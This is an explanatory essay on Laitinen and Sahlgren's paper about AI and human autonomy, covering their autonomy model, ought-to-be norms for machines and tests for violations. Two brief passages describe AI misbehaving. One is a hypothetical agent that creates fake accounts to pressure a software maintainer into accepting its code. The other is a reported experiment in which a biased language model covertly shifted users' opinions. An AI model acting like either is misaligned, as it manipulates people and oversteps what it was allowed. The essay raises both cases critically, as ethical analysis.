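# Laitinen and Sahlgren's "AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy"

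## What the paper says human autonomy consists of

Autonomy, from the Greek words for self and rule, is a person's self-determination, which means forming one's own view of what matters and living by it. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* examines what autonomy consists of, how AI systems support or undermine it, and whether it makes sense to demand respect for it from a machine that is not a moral agent. Arto Laitinen and Otto Sahlgren, philosophers at Tampere University in Finland, published the paper in the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* on 26 October 2021. In a plain summary of it, *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?*, they remark that debates on AI ethics often mention autonomy but rarely discuss it in detail.

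The paper is one of seven in a collection on human-centred AI, which is AI designed around the needs of the people who use it. The collection grew out of a workshop at the 2020 NordiCHI conference. Its editorial, *Respecting Human Autonomy through Human-Centered AI* (Väänänen, Sankaran and colleagues, 2021), lists Laitinen and Sahlgren's paper first, as a general philosophical account, before work on drone traffic, clinical decision support and home automation.

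Laitinen and Sahlgren build a model of autonomy from existing philosophy and AI ethics, and ask how an AI system could affect each part of it. They focus mainly on decision systems, which judge or sort people (loan applicants, for example), and recommender systems, which select items for a user by predicting preferences from data about that user and others. They expect the results to apply to other technology too. They leave out political and collective autonomy, as well as research on whether people feel autonomous, since a person can feel autonomous without being so.

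### Human and functional autonomy

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it runs without outside control. Laitinen and Sahlgren call this functional autonomy and attribute it to robot vacuum cleaners, bees and buffaloes alike. Human autonomy includes this independence and adequate control over one's own instincts and impulses, which most animals lack. It also includes practical rationality, which means weighing reasons for action, pursuing what one judges to be valuable, and refusing irrational urges. On their account, an animal or an intelligent machine may find clever means to an end, but its basic ends come from instinct or a programmer, and it cannot weigh whether a new end would be worth having.

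Laitinen and Sahlgren assert that last claim about machines without arguing for it. It matters little here, because their model describes the autonomy people have and what AI may do to it, whatever machines turn out to be capable of. The distinction between human and machine autonomy matters in practice for designers. Calvo, Peters and colleagues, whose work Laitinen and Sahlgren cite, also draw it in *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* (2020), where they say that responsible AI requires an ability to design for human autonomy and not just for the machine's.

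### The six parts of the model

Laitinen and Sahlgren say that full autonomy requires six things together, and that theories that stress only one of them are one-sided. They pair each one with a contrast case that describes its absence.

| Part | What it covers | Contrast case | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacities | The potential and the developed ability to determine one's own life | No potential, or potential that never developed | Aspect of autonomy |
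| Requirements | Duties, one's own and other people's, to respect and support autonomy | Merely apparent requirements, as under moral nihilism | Aspect of autonomy |
| Respect from others | Recognition as a self-determining person | Disrespect, manipulation, coercion | Aspect of autonomy |
| Self-respect | Seeing oneself as such a person, with related psychological conditions | Lowered self-respect | Aspect of autonomy |
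| Exercise | Actually thinking, deciding and living autonomously | A heteronomous life despite real opportunities | Aspect of autonomy |
| External resources | Material, economic, legal, cultural and informational means | Insufficient resources | Precondition only |

The last row differs from the others because it covers things autonomy requires, not parts of autonomy itself. People need oxygen to live, and must live to be autonomous, but having oxygen isn't part of being autonomous. The model treats money, laws and information the same way. Autonomy fails without them, but a person could have plenty of all three and still let others do their thinking.

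The requirements row is also odd because its contrast case, unlike the others, cannot befall a person. A requirement is a duty, and a duty does not disappear when someone breaches it. If an app manipulates its users, its makers are still bound by the duty not to manipulate. Requirements could be missing only if there were no genuine moral requirements at all, which no AI system can bring about. Laitinen and Sahlgren therefore list moral nihilism and error theory as the contrast case, the philosophical positions that nothing is right or wrong and that moral claims are uniformly false. When the model is used as a checklist, this row is best read as the reason why damage in the other rows is wrong. The paper's conclusion fits that reading, because it lists potentials, social recognition, self-respect and exercise as constitutive aspects, but not requirements.

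### Why the duties rest on capacities and potentials

Laitinen and Sahlgren find a loophole in the view that only people who are in fact autonomous have a right to respect for their autonomy. Suppose that a community brings up some of its children to obey, because of their sex or caste, and does it so thoroughly that they never come to lead lives of their own. As adults they are not in fact autonomous, so on this view they have no such right. Nobody could then criticise their upbringing as a violation of it, and the complaint would get weaker as the oppression became more complete.

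The paper's remedy is to base the duties on people's capacities and potentials, including those that others have hindered. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) distinguish the two in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter of their book on automated decision systems, and their distinction shows why the argument needs both. A hostage still has the capacity for autonomy and can use it once released, whereas an infant has only the potential to acquire it. Duties based on capacity alone would therefore cover the hostage but not someone whose upbringing stopped the capacity from forming, who has only the potential for it.

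The model gives people different rights at different stages, which accommodates a common philosophical objection to arguments from potential. The objection is that a potential holder of a status does not yet have the rights that go with it: a child who may one day be president does not command the army. Upbringing and practice turn the inborn potential into a full capacity at some point between infancy and adulthood. "Full" means sufficient, and everybody above the threshold counts equally, as every point inside a circle is equally inside it. Adults above the threshold have the full right to self-determination and bear full responsibility for what they do. Someone below it, through age or disability, has a right to take part in governing their own life. Potential alone gives a person only the right that others not treat them as lacking it or block its development.

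The duties are strict, and everyone owes them to everyone else. They hold prima facie, meaning they stand unless a weightier consideration overrides them. Laitinen and Sahlgren briefly justify the duties on the grounds that autonomy is valuable in itself and is part of human dignity. They add that it is also part of well-being, at least according to self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation.

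### Respect, self-respect and exercise

Few would dispute that people, who start out only potentially autonomous, need recognition from others to become fully so. Laitinen and Sahlgren side with theories of relational autonomy, which make the stronger claim that respect from others is part of being autonomous as well as a cause of it. This respect can be thin, meaning that others don't interfere with a person, or thick, meaning that they actively help the person develop. It can come from individuals or from institutions, above all the law.

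An AI system directly affects this part of autonomy through how it works: whether the consent it asks for is meaningful, which alternatives and what information it gives people, and how much control they keep over their data. It has an indirect effect when its widespread use changes which ways of living remain open, even if no designer intended this. Machines cannot literally respect anybody, so the paper recasts the duty of respect as a norm about what machines ought to be like.

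Self-respect is the counterpart to respect from others. When others judge people incapable of self-determination because of the group they belong to, those people can come to believe it themselves. Technology can contribute to this, as in Laitinen and Sahlgren's example of search engines that reinforce racial stereotypes and so shape how users see themselves as well as others.

A person can have the capacity, the recognition and the opportunity, and still not live autonomously. The paper calls such a life heteronomous, meaning that something other than oneself governs it. It follows Immanuel Kant in applying the term broadly. Blind obedience to authority or tradition is heteronomous, as is life under manipulation or coercion. So are acting on every whim without asking whether one ought to, and choosing arbitrarily. Autonomy therefore requires more than negative freedom, the absence of obstacles,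 since a person can act on every whim without facing any. Autonomy in the fullest sense means choosing freely, for reasons one can understand and endorse, with no history of manipulation behind the choice. An autonomous person may still change their mind, provided that the change is not arbitrary.

### Degrees of importance, and the case for a rich model

Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor to show that some interferences matter more than others. Hindering someone's religious freedom is serious, while a red traffic light barely affects people's autonomy, although it also stops them from doing what they want. The number of restrictions cannot explain the difference, since a driver may meet dozens of red lights in a week. We can explain it only by saying what is important in a human life, so judgements about autonomy are evaluative. Even the liberal ideal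 of neutral respect for everybody's autonomy relies on a particular understanding of autonomy.

The paper draws two slightly different lessons from the red light example. It says that violations in trivial matters count for less, and in the next sentence that the red light is not really a violation at all. The difference matters when assessing a recommender system. An annoying default setting would be a small wrong that needs some small justification under the first lesson, but it would need none under the second.

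Laitinen and Sahlgren's account of autonomy has many parts because every judgement about autonomy draws on some conception of it, and a conception with more dimensions is less likely to miss something important. They aim for a "maximally informative" account, open to revision, and hope it will help even readers who reject some of its parts.

Rubel and colleagues, by contrast, describe their conception as lightweight, because it makes few commitments, and ecumenical, because it is compatible with many rival theories. A case they take from the philosopher Marina Oshana shows the kind of dispute they want to avoid. A woman chooses to be the subservient "angel of the house". She has reflected on her values and finds the life wholly gratifying, but she has no say in important family decisions and has not acquired the skills or social standing to change her situation. On John Christman's theory,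 the woman as described is autonomous, because she can form values and act on them, and would not feel alienated from those values after sustained reflection. Oshana holds that she is not autonomous, because she lacks the actual power to run her life. Rubel and colleagues do not choose between the two theories. The theories largely agree about which treatment wrongs people in respect of their autonomy, and an analysis of algorithmic systems can start from that agreement.

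The six-part model need not yield a single verdict on the woman either. Her capacities are intact and she endorses how she lives, but she seems to have too little respect from others and too few resources. Sahlgren and Laitinen note in their summary that autonomy can come in degrees within each dimension, so the model gives a profile of a person's autonomy. This is useful for judging software because it shows which parts of autonomy are deficient. However, the paper gives no rule for weighing a gain in one part against a loss in another, as when a system widens someone's options but erodes their self-respect.

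The two approaches are also closer than their labels suggest. Rubel and colleagues end up requiring a range of attractive options, conditions of self-respect and relative financial independence, all of which Laitinen and Sahlgren's model includes.

### The resources that autonomy needs

The paper first discusses material and economic resources. A person who cannot afford a book cannot decide whether to read it. AI is relevant because automated systems increasingly mediate access to jobs, credit, schooling, health care and social security. Software that wrongly cuts off a benefit payment limits what the recipient can decide to do, even though it doesn't interfere with anyone's reasoning.

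Laitinen and Sahlgren list legal resources but do not discuss them separately. In their summary, they say that people cannot fully develop or exercise autonomy if the law does not recognise them as persons of equal worth. They add that an AI system damages these resources when someone uses it, knowingly or not, to undermine the institutions that give people access to their rights.

Cultural resources include the idea of autonomy itself, which some past societies may not have had. They also include practices to choose among, since nobody can aim to become a footballer where there is no football. The range of options has to be sufficient, but past some point more alternatives add nothing to the possibility of autonomous choice. AI can make cultural works more accessible and help people create new ones. It can also narrow the range of options, for example if recommender systems make what everyone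 watches and reads more alike. Laitinen and Sahlgren raise this as a question and give no evidence that it has happened. They also ask whether people who want to live without the technology, perhaps for ecological reasons, still have a real chance to.

Psychological conditions, such as courage and freedom from addiction, fall on both sides of the model's main division. Laitinen and Sahlgren count them as part of the capacities and self-respect, and also as prerequisites for exercising autonomy. A compulsive attachment to digital gadgets damages both.

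### Information

Information gets little attention in general theories of autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren think it deserves emphasis for AI because AI systems are often opaque, and they credit Rubel and colleagues with pioneering this point. People need to receive information, which is a matter of transparency, and to have a say in whether information about them is shared, which is a matter of privacy.

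The argument for transparency distinguishes practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand and evaluate one's own situation. A defendant whom a risk-assessment tool has scored as likely to reoffend needs information to exercise both, by contesting the score and judging whether the court has treated them fairly. According to Laitinen and Sahlgren, a person's claim to information is clearest where a system has restricted their agency and an explanation would lessen the harm. People can rationally endorse or reject a system only once they know how it works, and keeping them from that knowledge is comparable to deceiving them. Good enough reasons can outweigh the claim to information.

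In their chapter, Rubel and colleagues give cognitive agency more independence than Laitinen and Sahlgren do. They hold that information matters even when the person can do nothing with it, so a defendant with no appeal left would still have a claim to it. They also call information a component of autonomy, so a person has already lost some autonomy when a system withholds it from them. Laitinen and Sahlgren instead class information as an external resource that autonomy depends on.

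The paper relies on the philosopher Lanzing's distinction between informational privacy, which is control over one's personal information, and decisional privacy, which is control over how far others may comment on, interpret or interfere with the way one leads one's life. An insurer that obtains data from a customer's fitness tracker without permission breaches informational privacy. If it then sends the customer advice about exercise, it also intrudes on decisional privacy, even if the advice is sound and the customer ignores it. Lanzing argues that privacy is valuable partly because people cannot develop or exercise autonomous decision-making without it. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that a platform can violate privacy norms by changing its data policy on a whim, because the data then flows where users had no reason to expect it.

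The paper treats control over one's digital identity as a way of exercising autonomy. People govern how they appear to others, and for some social categories (gender, on some theories) others are supposed to follow a person's own identification. Online, the available data fields limit how people can identify and present themselves. Laitinen and Sahlgren cite Smith, who argues that social media sites centre on "corporatised identities" at the expense of genuine self-presentation, and that commercial preferences are replacing the varied, authentic ones that should structure people's lives. They add the Kantian objection that producing such identities mainly benefits the companies financially, and so treats users as means rather than ends.

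Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish disrespect for a person's control over their digital identity from a lack of the resources needed for that control. Using software to guess a user's gender without consent is disrespectful, and a form with no category for non-binary users leaves them no meaningful way to identify themselves. The resources include data protection law and access to the technology. Even in a country where both are adequate, a platform can still assign users identities they never chose.

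## How a duty between people becomes a requirement on a machine

The duty to respect a person's autonomy applies to moral agents, meaning beings that can have duties and be held responsible for breaching them. Laitinen and Sahlgren think no present machine is a moral agent. But a machine can obstruct someone's life as effectively as a person can, so they have to explain how anyone could demand respect from an AI system.

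In their summary, Laitinen and Sahlgren imagine somebody's Sunday walk being blocked by an overeager salesperson, a fallen tree or a malfunctioning delivery robot. The walker is equally stuck in each case, but only the salesperson has breached a duty. The tree and the robot are not subject to what the paper calls ought-to-do norms, which concern what an agent should do. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that the robot is still subject to ought-to-be norms, which concern what a thing should be like.

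### Whether machines are moral agents

The argument does not depend on a firm view about machine minds. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept that an artefact could one day meet the conditions of moral agency, and they note that experts disagree about whether present systems do. A machine that met the conditions would literally have duties to respect people's autonomy. But everyone can agree that some machines are not moral agents and still obstruct people, and the account of ought-to-be norms applies to these machines.

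Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue at more length that current AI lacks agency. In their sense, even a bacterium has basic agency, because it keeps adjusting to its surroundings to keep itself alive. They say AI systems optimise outcomes that somebody else has specified. Autonomous agency also requires setting one's own goals, choosing among worthwhile options and revising one's values after reflection. They compare current AI systems to people with oppressive upbringings, because training imposes "values" that the systems cannot critically revise. On the standard view, moral agency requires rational deliberation and a grasp of what morality demands, which is why nobody blames a bear for theft when it purposefully takes food from campers.

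Formosa and colleagues describe language models as static and fundamentally reactive, which fits the chatbots of a few years ago better than agents that now work through long tasks by themselves. Their point about the origin of goals applies better to these agents, since a system can pursue a goal for hours without having chosen it. But the bacterium didn't choose survival as its goal either, so the lack of choice cannot by itself show that machines lack basic agency.

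Formosa and colleagues leave open the possibility that future machines could have limited moral agency, which they explain using toasters. A plain toaster can burn someone's hand. A better one has a warning light because its designers thought about safety, but it is no more a moral agent than the first. A toaster that turned on the light because it had concluded that it ought to warn people would be what the philosopher James Moor calls an explicit ethical agent. If a system could deliberate like this across a wide range of new cases, it might count as a limited moral agent, even without consciousness. Ought-to-be norms require much less, and the toaster with the warning light can satisfy them.

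### Hearts and clocks

The idea of an ought-to-be norm is older than AI ethics. Laitinen and Sahlgren cite a 1968 paper on language by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and later books by Ralph Wedgwood and Raimo Tuomela. Their own examples are hearts and clocks. A heart ought to be such that it pumps blood, but it has no duty to pump. Similarly, "Clocks ought to show the time" means that a clock ought to be such that people can read the time from it. A clock that people can't read the time from is broken, but it hasn't wronged anyone. No such norm applies to stones and rivers, and natural forces explain how they move.

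### From the duty to the norm

Laitinen and Sahlgren derive, in four steps, norms for machines from the duties people have. The delivery robot can serve as the example throughout.

1. Ask what a moral agent in the machine's place would owe the people it affects. A human courier would have to leave the walker room to pass, unless there were a weightier reason not to.
2. Keep the content of that duty. The objection to the blockage is what it does to the walker, and it does the same whether a courier or a robot is standing there.
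3. Restate the content as a description of the machine. The robot ought to be such that it does not stop people from walking where they are free to walk.
4. Assign duties to the people who can make the machine fit the description. Engineers should design it to keep clear of walkers, sellers should warn buyers of its faults, and users and maintenance staff should keep it working. Legislators can set rules for robots on public paths.

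Laitinen and Sahlgren call this approach victim-based, because the content of the norm comes from the effects on the person at the receiving end. They also call it a simulation approach, because it treats the machine as if it were a moral agent to work out what the machine should be like. A machine that works as these norms require shows quasi-respect, meaning that it does what respect would call for, although it cannot regard anyone as a person.

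The robot's options may differ from the courier's. It cannot apologise, but it may be able to stop short, reverse or wait beside the path. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that each thing a machine can do in a situation is either acceptable or unacceptable in light of the norms. But the robot in their example has broken down and may be able to do nothing at all, so demanding that it move would be pointless. It can still be true that the robot ought to have been more reliable, or light enough for a passer-by to push aside. A norm about what the machine should be like therefore covers a failure that a norm about what it should do at that moment would not.

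The simulation is easiest when a person could do the machine's job. *Human autonomy at risk* (2024) distinguishes AI systems that take on agential roles from systems that people use as tools. It is harder to say what a moral agent in a tool's place would owe anybody. Laitinen and Sahlgren restrict the derivation to machines with "a sufficiently similar range of functional abilities", but they don't say how similar the abilities have to be.

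### Violation, neglect and self-preservation

Some duties of respect are negative and forbid people to treat each other in certain ways. Others are positive and require people to help each other. The paper calls the breach of a negative duty a violation of autonomy and the breach of a positive duty neglect. Both terms also apply to machines. The robot on the path violates the walker's autonomy. A care robot neglects its user's autonomy if it never gets in her way but also never helps her go where she wants.

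Laitinen and Sahlgren are less clear about how much help a machine ought to give. In the paper they treat support for autonomy as a duty, but in their summary they call helping others to develop and exercise it "a morally praiseworthy goal", which sounds optional. A designer would need to know which they mean, because a product that merely leaves its users alone would not fulfil a duty to support their autonomy.

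The simulation also needs a correction because people have a right to look after themselves and machines presumably do not. Laitinen and Sahlgren credit this point to a reviewer and raise it when discussing the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save from a runaway trolley. If the only way to save the people on the track is to wreck the trolley, a human driver who would die in the crash need not do it, but an empty automated trolley ought to be such that it wrecks itself. Its owner would lose a trolley, but the machine has no claim of its own to be spared.

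The difference might remain even if machines became moral agents. Formosa and colleagues suggest that only a conscious being can be a moral patient, a being to whom others owe duties, because only a conscious being can register harm to its interests. Limited moral agency might not require consciousness. A machine that had such agency without consciousness would have duties to others but no claim of its own to survive. Formosa and colleagues acknowledge that the link between consciousness and moral patiency needs more defence than they give it.

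### Where the comparison with clocks stops

A clock should show the time because that is what clocks are for. The requirement to respect autonomy comes instead from the person the machine affects, and it can conflict with the machine's function. For example, an app built to keep people scrolling against their better judgement works as its makers intended when they keep scrolling, even though it fails to respect their autonomy.

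Laitinen and Sahlgren answer this by treating respect for autonomy as a side constraint on the ought-to-be norms that derive from a machine's purpose. A side constraint limits how the machine may pursue its aim, whatever the aim is. By the same reasoning, a clock that kept perfect time but gave its owner electric shocks would satisfy the norm of its function and breach a side constraint. The answer works, but it gives the examples of hearts and clocks a smaller part in the argument, because they show only that norms can apply to things that have no duties. The argument has to rely on the duties between people to show that one of those norms concerns autonomy.

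The answer also works better for violations of autonomy than for neglect of it. A side constraint rules out certain ways of delivering a parcel, but a requirement to support people's autonomy gives the robot's makers a second aim, which they would need a separate reason to accept. The machine's role may provide that reason. A human carer owes a client more help than a courier owes a stranger on the path, so a care robot that simulates human duties would have to help people more than a delivery robot would.

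A further difficulty is that the fallen tree affects the walker just as the robot does. If the norm came only from that effect, it would apply to the tree too. The tree's lack of a function can't exempt it, because the norm about autonomy doesn't come from function. A sensible reply is that people make robots and could make them differently, but then the norm on the machine depends partly on what its makers can do.

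Laitinen and Sahlgren derive the makers' duties from how the machine ought to be. A sceptic could instead say that norms on machines are only shorthand for the duties of people. Laitinen and Sahlgren's approach has practical advantages. The engineer and the seller have different duties, but both can use the same description of the robot to see what their work should achieve. People can also judge that a robot is not as it ought to be before they have found anyone at fault.

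### Other accounts of respectful machines

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, report Babushkina's view that robots can be respectful or disrespectful only as mediators that reveal the attitudes of the humans behind them. Alberts and colleagues object that designers cannot fully control what a generative model produces, and that a user may feel disrespected even when nobody intended it.

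Alberts and colleagues instead treat a conversational system as a social actor with duties in the interaction itself, whatever the system or its designer intends. It should affirm the user's sense of autonomy, competence and self-worth. For example, it should not act on a user's behalf without permission, and it should wait to be asked before giving extra help. Context matters as much as wording. "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" contains no offensive language, but a user may well read it as sarcasm. Laitinen and Sahlgren could restate most of these duties as ought-to-be norms, and their account would gain from the attention to tone and long-term relationships.

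The two accounts protect different things, however. Alberts and colleagues rely heavily on psychological evidence that people need to feel autonomous, whereas Laitinen and Sahlgren set that feeling aside because it can be mistaken, and a skilful manipulator may leave it intact. Alberts and colleagues also forbid manipulation, but harm to the user's sense of autonomy cannot be the whole reason for the ban if the user never notices. Their account also centres on users in conversation with a system, while the victim-based approach covers anyone the machine affects, including a loan applicant who never deals with the software that scores the application.

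Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues (2022), in *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems*, make respect a design goal alongside principles such as fairness. They treat respect as arising in action, so designers can ask whether a device behaves respectfully without first deciding whether it has a moral capacity. Designers and organisations also show respect or disrespect through the device, from data collection onwards. Their approach resembles quasi-respect combined with duties on the makers, but they draw on many theories of respect and do not derive the requirements from a single one.

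Those theories sometimes conflict, which is also a problem for the simulation. Seymour and colleagues contrast Kantian respect, under which a system should not override a user's choice even when it predicts that the choice is bad for them, with care respect, under which it might have to pursue the user's needs against their stated wishes. They add that defenders of care respect do not favour paternalism as such. If people disagree about what a human adviser would owe the user, we cannot settle what the machine should be like by asking what a moral agent would do in its place.

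Quasi-normativity is a different idea from quasi-respect. Redaelli's *Artificial Intelligence and Quasi-Normativity*, which does not discuss Laitinen and Sahlgren, uses the term for the pull that AI outputs exert on people. Accurate predictions incline people to follow them, but on Redaelli's view a person is not bound by them until they have reflected and approved. One of Redaelli's examples is prenatal ultrasound, which makes expectant parents into decision-makers without dictating what they decide. Ought-to-be norms, by contrast, are requirements on machines that arise from people's autonomy.

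### Who is responsible for the machine

Laitinen and Sahlgren say that responsibility is, or should be, distributed among engineers, salespeople, users, maintenance people and legislators. In their clock example, clockmakers ought to make clocks that work, sellers should warn customers about unreliable ones, and people who arrange to meet should tell each other if their clocks run badly. They do not say how to divide the responsibility when several of these people fail at once. Suppose that the delivery robot stalls because of a battery fault that its engineers knew about, its seller kept quiet about and its operator put off repairing. All of them have breached a duty, but the account does not settle who must compensate the walker or whose failure was worst.

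The division is harder for AI than for clocks. An article on AIhub describes an "accountability vacuum" that arises because no single actor controls the whole chain of events, autonomous systems act faster than people can intervene, and existing law and ethics have gaps. It also warns that blaming a failure on a system's autonomy distracts from the human decisions behind it. The fourth step of the derivation is essential because, without it, ought-to-be norms would invite the same evasion: a company could admit that its robot was not as it ought to be and stop there. *Asking the right questions* (2025) takes up the task that the paper leaves open, identifying what different stakeholders should do about AI's effects on autonomy within an organisation's governance. It finds that most existing governance approaches overlook autonomy or treat it as marginal.

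The account also applies to systems far more capable than a delivery robot. Alberts and colleagues anticipate agents that approach people unprompted and push an agenda. Suppose such an agent made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting its code. A person who did this would wrong the maintainer, so on Laitinen and Sahlgren's account the agent ought to be such that it does not do this, whether or not it is a moral agent. Its developer and whoever put it to work would also have duties to prevent this behavior.

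## Checking an AI system for violations of autonomy

Laitinen and Sahlgren list eight ways one person can violate another's autonomy, and for each they state a norm about what an AI system ought to be like. Someone assessing a system can use the eight as tests. Most of the examples below come from their later summary, a blog post for designers.

| Violation | Test: does this happen? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
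| Direct interference | The system physically prevents someone from doing something | A delivery robot blocks a path |
| Coercion | It forces someone to choose one thing instead of another | A recommender has no opt-out |
| Manipulation and deception | It manipulates or deceives someone into wanting or doing something | A deepfake carries no notice that it is fake |
| Nudging | It uses cues to steer someone who could have gone either way, and nobody could openly declare this | A feed rearranges a user's options continuously and opaquely |
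| Paternalism | It decides for someone, for their own good | A health tracker imposes its own idea of well-being |
| Cognitive heteronomy | Someone willingly defers to it instead of forming their own judgement | Staff get used to accepting whatever a decision tool recommends |
| Denial of autonomy | It treats someone as incapable of self-determination, or as having no right to it | Predictions reproduce racial or gender stereotypes |
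| Denial of self-chosen labels | It disregards how someone defines themselves | Software guesses a person's gender or emotions |

Failing any of the eight tests is a prima facie violation of autonomy, so a weightier reason can justify a design that fails one. A product can also fail several tests at once. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that some health trackers manipulate users by getting them to compare themselves with others, and their summary also uses health trackers to illustrate paternalism.

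The wording of several norms is also better in the summary. Earlier in the paper, Laitinen and Sahlgren write that a system "ought not quasi-coerce" a person, which sounds like an order to the machine. In the summary, they write that it "ought to be such that it does not quasi-coerce" anyone. This wording fits their view that machines have no duties, and it describes something a designer can check.

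### Coercion and hidden influence

Coercion takes away a person's meaningful options, or makes an offer they cannot refuse, without interfering with their reasoning. By this standard, Laitinen and Sahlgren find that most existing applications are not coercive. Spotify users, for example, don't have to play the songs it recommends. If the catalogue lacks a listener's favourite niche genre, Laitinen and Sahlgren consider that a shortage of cultural resources rather than disrespect.

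It is therefore odd that their summary's example of coercion is a recommender that has no opt-out or offers no meaningful alternatives. Someone who cannot switch off a music service's recommendations but can still search for any song has lost very little. A missing opt-out looks more like coercion where the recommendations are the only way to reach the content, or where people must accept them to use a service they cannot do without. It is more useful to check what remains available to a user who ignores the recommendations than to check only for an opt-out.

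Rules around the software can also remove options, and inspecting only the interface would miss them. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted to them. NarxCare only advises, but doctors who prescribe more than it recommends risk losing their licence and even being prosecuted.

Manipulation is harder to test for, because the paper's table defines it circularly, as one party "manipulating" another to value something. The paper's text relies on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. Unlike a coerced person, who usually knows what is constraining them, a manipulated person does not understand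 their own motives at the time and feels played if they find out.

Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, as when someone gets their partner to clean the house by falsely announcing a visit from their mother. Laitinen and Sahlgren say that some deception is not manipulation. The disagreement matters little here, since they count both deception and manipulation as violations of autonomy.

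Whether intention is required matters more. Susser and colleagues require it, but a recommender trained to maximise viewing time could exploit a weakness that its makers never thought about. Buijsman and colleagues report an experiment in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased towards one answer. The posts tended to reflect the model's bias, and so did the opinions people gave afterwards. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. The experimenters had chosen the bias, but a commercial model could have one by accident and influence people in the same way. An ought-to-be norm also covers the accidental case, because it concerns the effect on the user.

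Laitinen and Sahlgren require a nudge to be an influence that can, "when asked, be openly declared, known, and accepted". Susser and colleagues look at whether a nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a bias or corrects one. They don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, but they think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulates its customers, even if the benefit justifies it. The cafeteria would pass Laitinen and Sahlgren's test if its manager explained the layout to anyone who asked and customers accepted it. This is a weakness in the test, because people rarely ask about an influence they haven't noticed. A recommender that tells users unprompted why it chose an item meets a better standard.

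Laitinen and Sahlgren disagree with critics who think that constant, personalised nudging by software ("hypernudging") is a different and worse kind of influence. They think it differs from ordinary recommendation in degree and scope, and that it undermines autonomy because it is opaque. They also endorse the philosopher John Danaher's warning against treating users as helpless. People can often decide whether and how to use an AI assistant, and a critic who assumes otherwise fails to respect their autonomy.

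### Paternalism: a worked case

According to Laitinen and Sahlgren, benevolent interference with an adult's choices must meet at least four conditions, which they take from the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp. First, the person would suffer a substantial and preventable harm or loss of benefit without the interference. Second, the interference is highly likely to prevent this. Third, its likely benefits outweigh its risks and harms. Fourth, no less restrictive interference would secure the same benefit.

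In an invented case, a gaming app flags 1,000 users as compulsive and hides new games from them. Without this, 600 of them would each lose €200. Hiding the games prevents 450 of those losses. The app flagged the other 400 users wrongly, and missing the games costs each of them €20.

1. **Harm.** The 600 compulsive users each face a preventable loss of €200, which we can assume is substantial for them. The other 400 face no such harm.
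2. **Likelihood.** Hiding the games works for 450 of the 600 users at risk, or 75%. But the app cannot tell which of the flagged users are really at risk, so the chance that it helps any given one is only 45%. The condition does not specify which figure to use, and 45% is hardly "highly likely".
3. **Weight.** The benefit is 450 × €200 = €90,000, and the cost is 400 × €20 = €8,000. The benefit would still be larger if the cost to each wrongly flagged user were ten times as high. However, this calculation puts no price on overriding the choices of 1,000 people, and it sets gains to some users against losses to others, who get nothing in return.
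4. **Minimal interference.** Suppose that the app could instead offer an openly declared spending limit that users opt into, and that this would prevent the same 450 losses. Hiding the games then fails the condition, and is unjustified despite its net benefit of €82,000.

This result depends on the limit working as well as hiding the games. If the limit prevented only 300 losses, hiding the games would save users another €30,000, and no gentler measure would achieve the full benefit. The app's makers would then have to judge whether the extra money was worth the extra interference, and the four conditions include no method for deciding this. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that the reasons for a paternalistic nudge should fit the person's reasonable interests, and that whoever is responsible should declare them when asked. If the makers did not disclose the hidden games, the app would fail this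 requirement too.

The opt-in limit is hardly paternalism, since users choose it. It also addresses a problem that Laitinen and Sahlgren discuss under denial of autonomy. Recommenders learn from clicks, which reveal what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called first-order desires. They usually miss second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. For example, a gaming addict who is trying to quit may still want to play, but also want to lose that desire. The system may keep recommending the latest games because it treats past behaviour as a guide to what the person wants now. An option such as "do not show me this kind of content" lets users correct that assumption.

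### Group statistics and individual treatment

Laitinen and Sahlgren cite the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's worry that algorithmic decisions, which rely partly on data about other people, turn individuals into objects and can defeat their autonomy. If that were right, no change to the interface would help, because the problem would be statistical prediction itself.

Their reply comes from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Everyone has to generalise, but a decision-maker can still treat people as individuals if the information it uses captures the morally relevant facts about them in enough detail. A lender that predicts default from an applicant's income and repayment record still uses statistics about other borrowers, but it considers facts about the applicant that bear on the loan, whereas a lender that uses only the applicant's postcode does not. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest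 asking whether reasonable people would endorse the use of the information.

The reply doesn't rule out cases in which it is wrong to rely on prediction, however detailed the data. Laitinen and Sahlgren give the example of the vote, which a democracy owes to everyone regardless of how they have voted or intend to vote. The reply also doesn't settle how much detail is enough, and more detail usually means collecting more personal data, which reduces privacy.

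### When delegation is a problem

Laitinen and Sahlgren do not treat all willing reliance on an adviser as cognitive heteronomy, although the test for it would if taken literally. Following Danaher, they say that handing over a task can itself be an autonomous act if it is deliberate and free of coercion and manipulation, especially if it leaves time for something more meaningful. They borrow the term "meta-autonomy" from Floridi and colleagues for the power to decide which decisions to make oneself. A person who lets software plan their meals but can take the job back at any time still has this power.

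Even when people freely choose to delegate a task to an AI system, they may become less able to do it themselves. Danaher thinks the danger depends on the task's role in the person's life and on whether they might need to manage it unaided. It also matters whether the weakness spreads to other areas of life, and whether the person gains more autonomy than they lose. Losing a skill also affects whether the delegation remains a free choice, because someone who can no longer make a decision themselves can't really take it back from the system.

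### Do the conflicts come from design?

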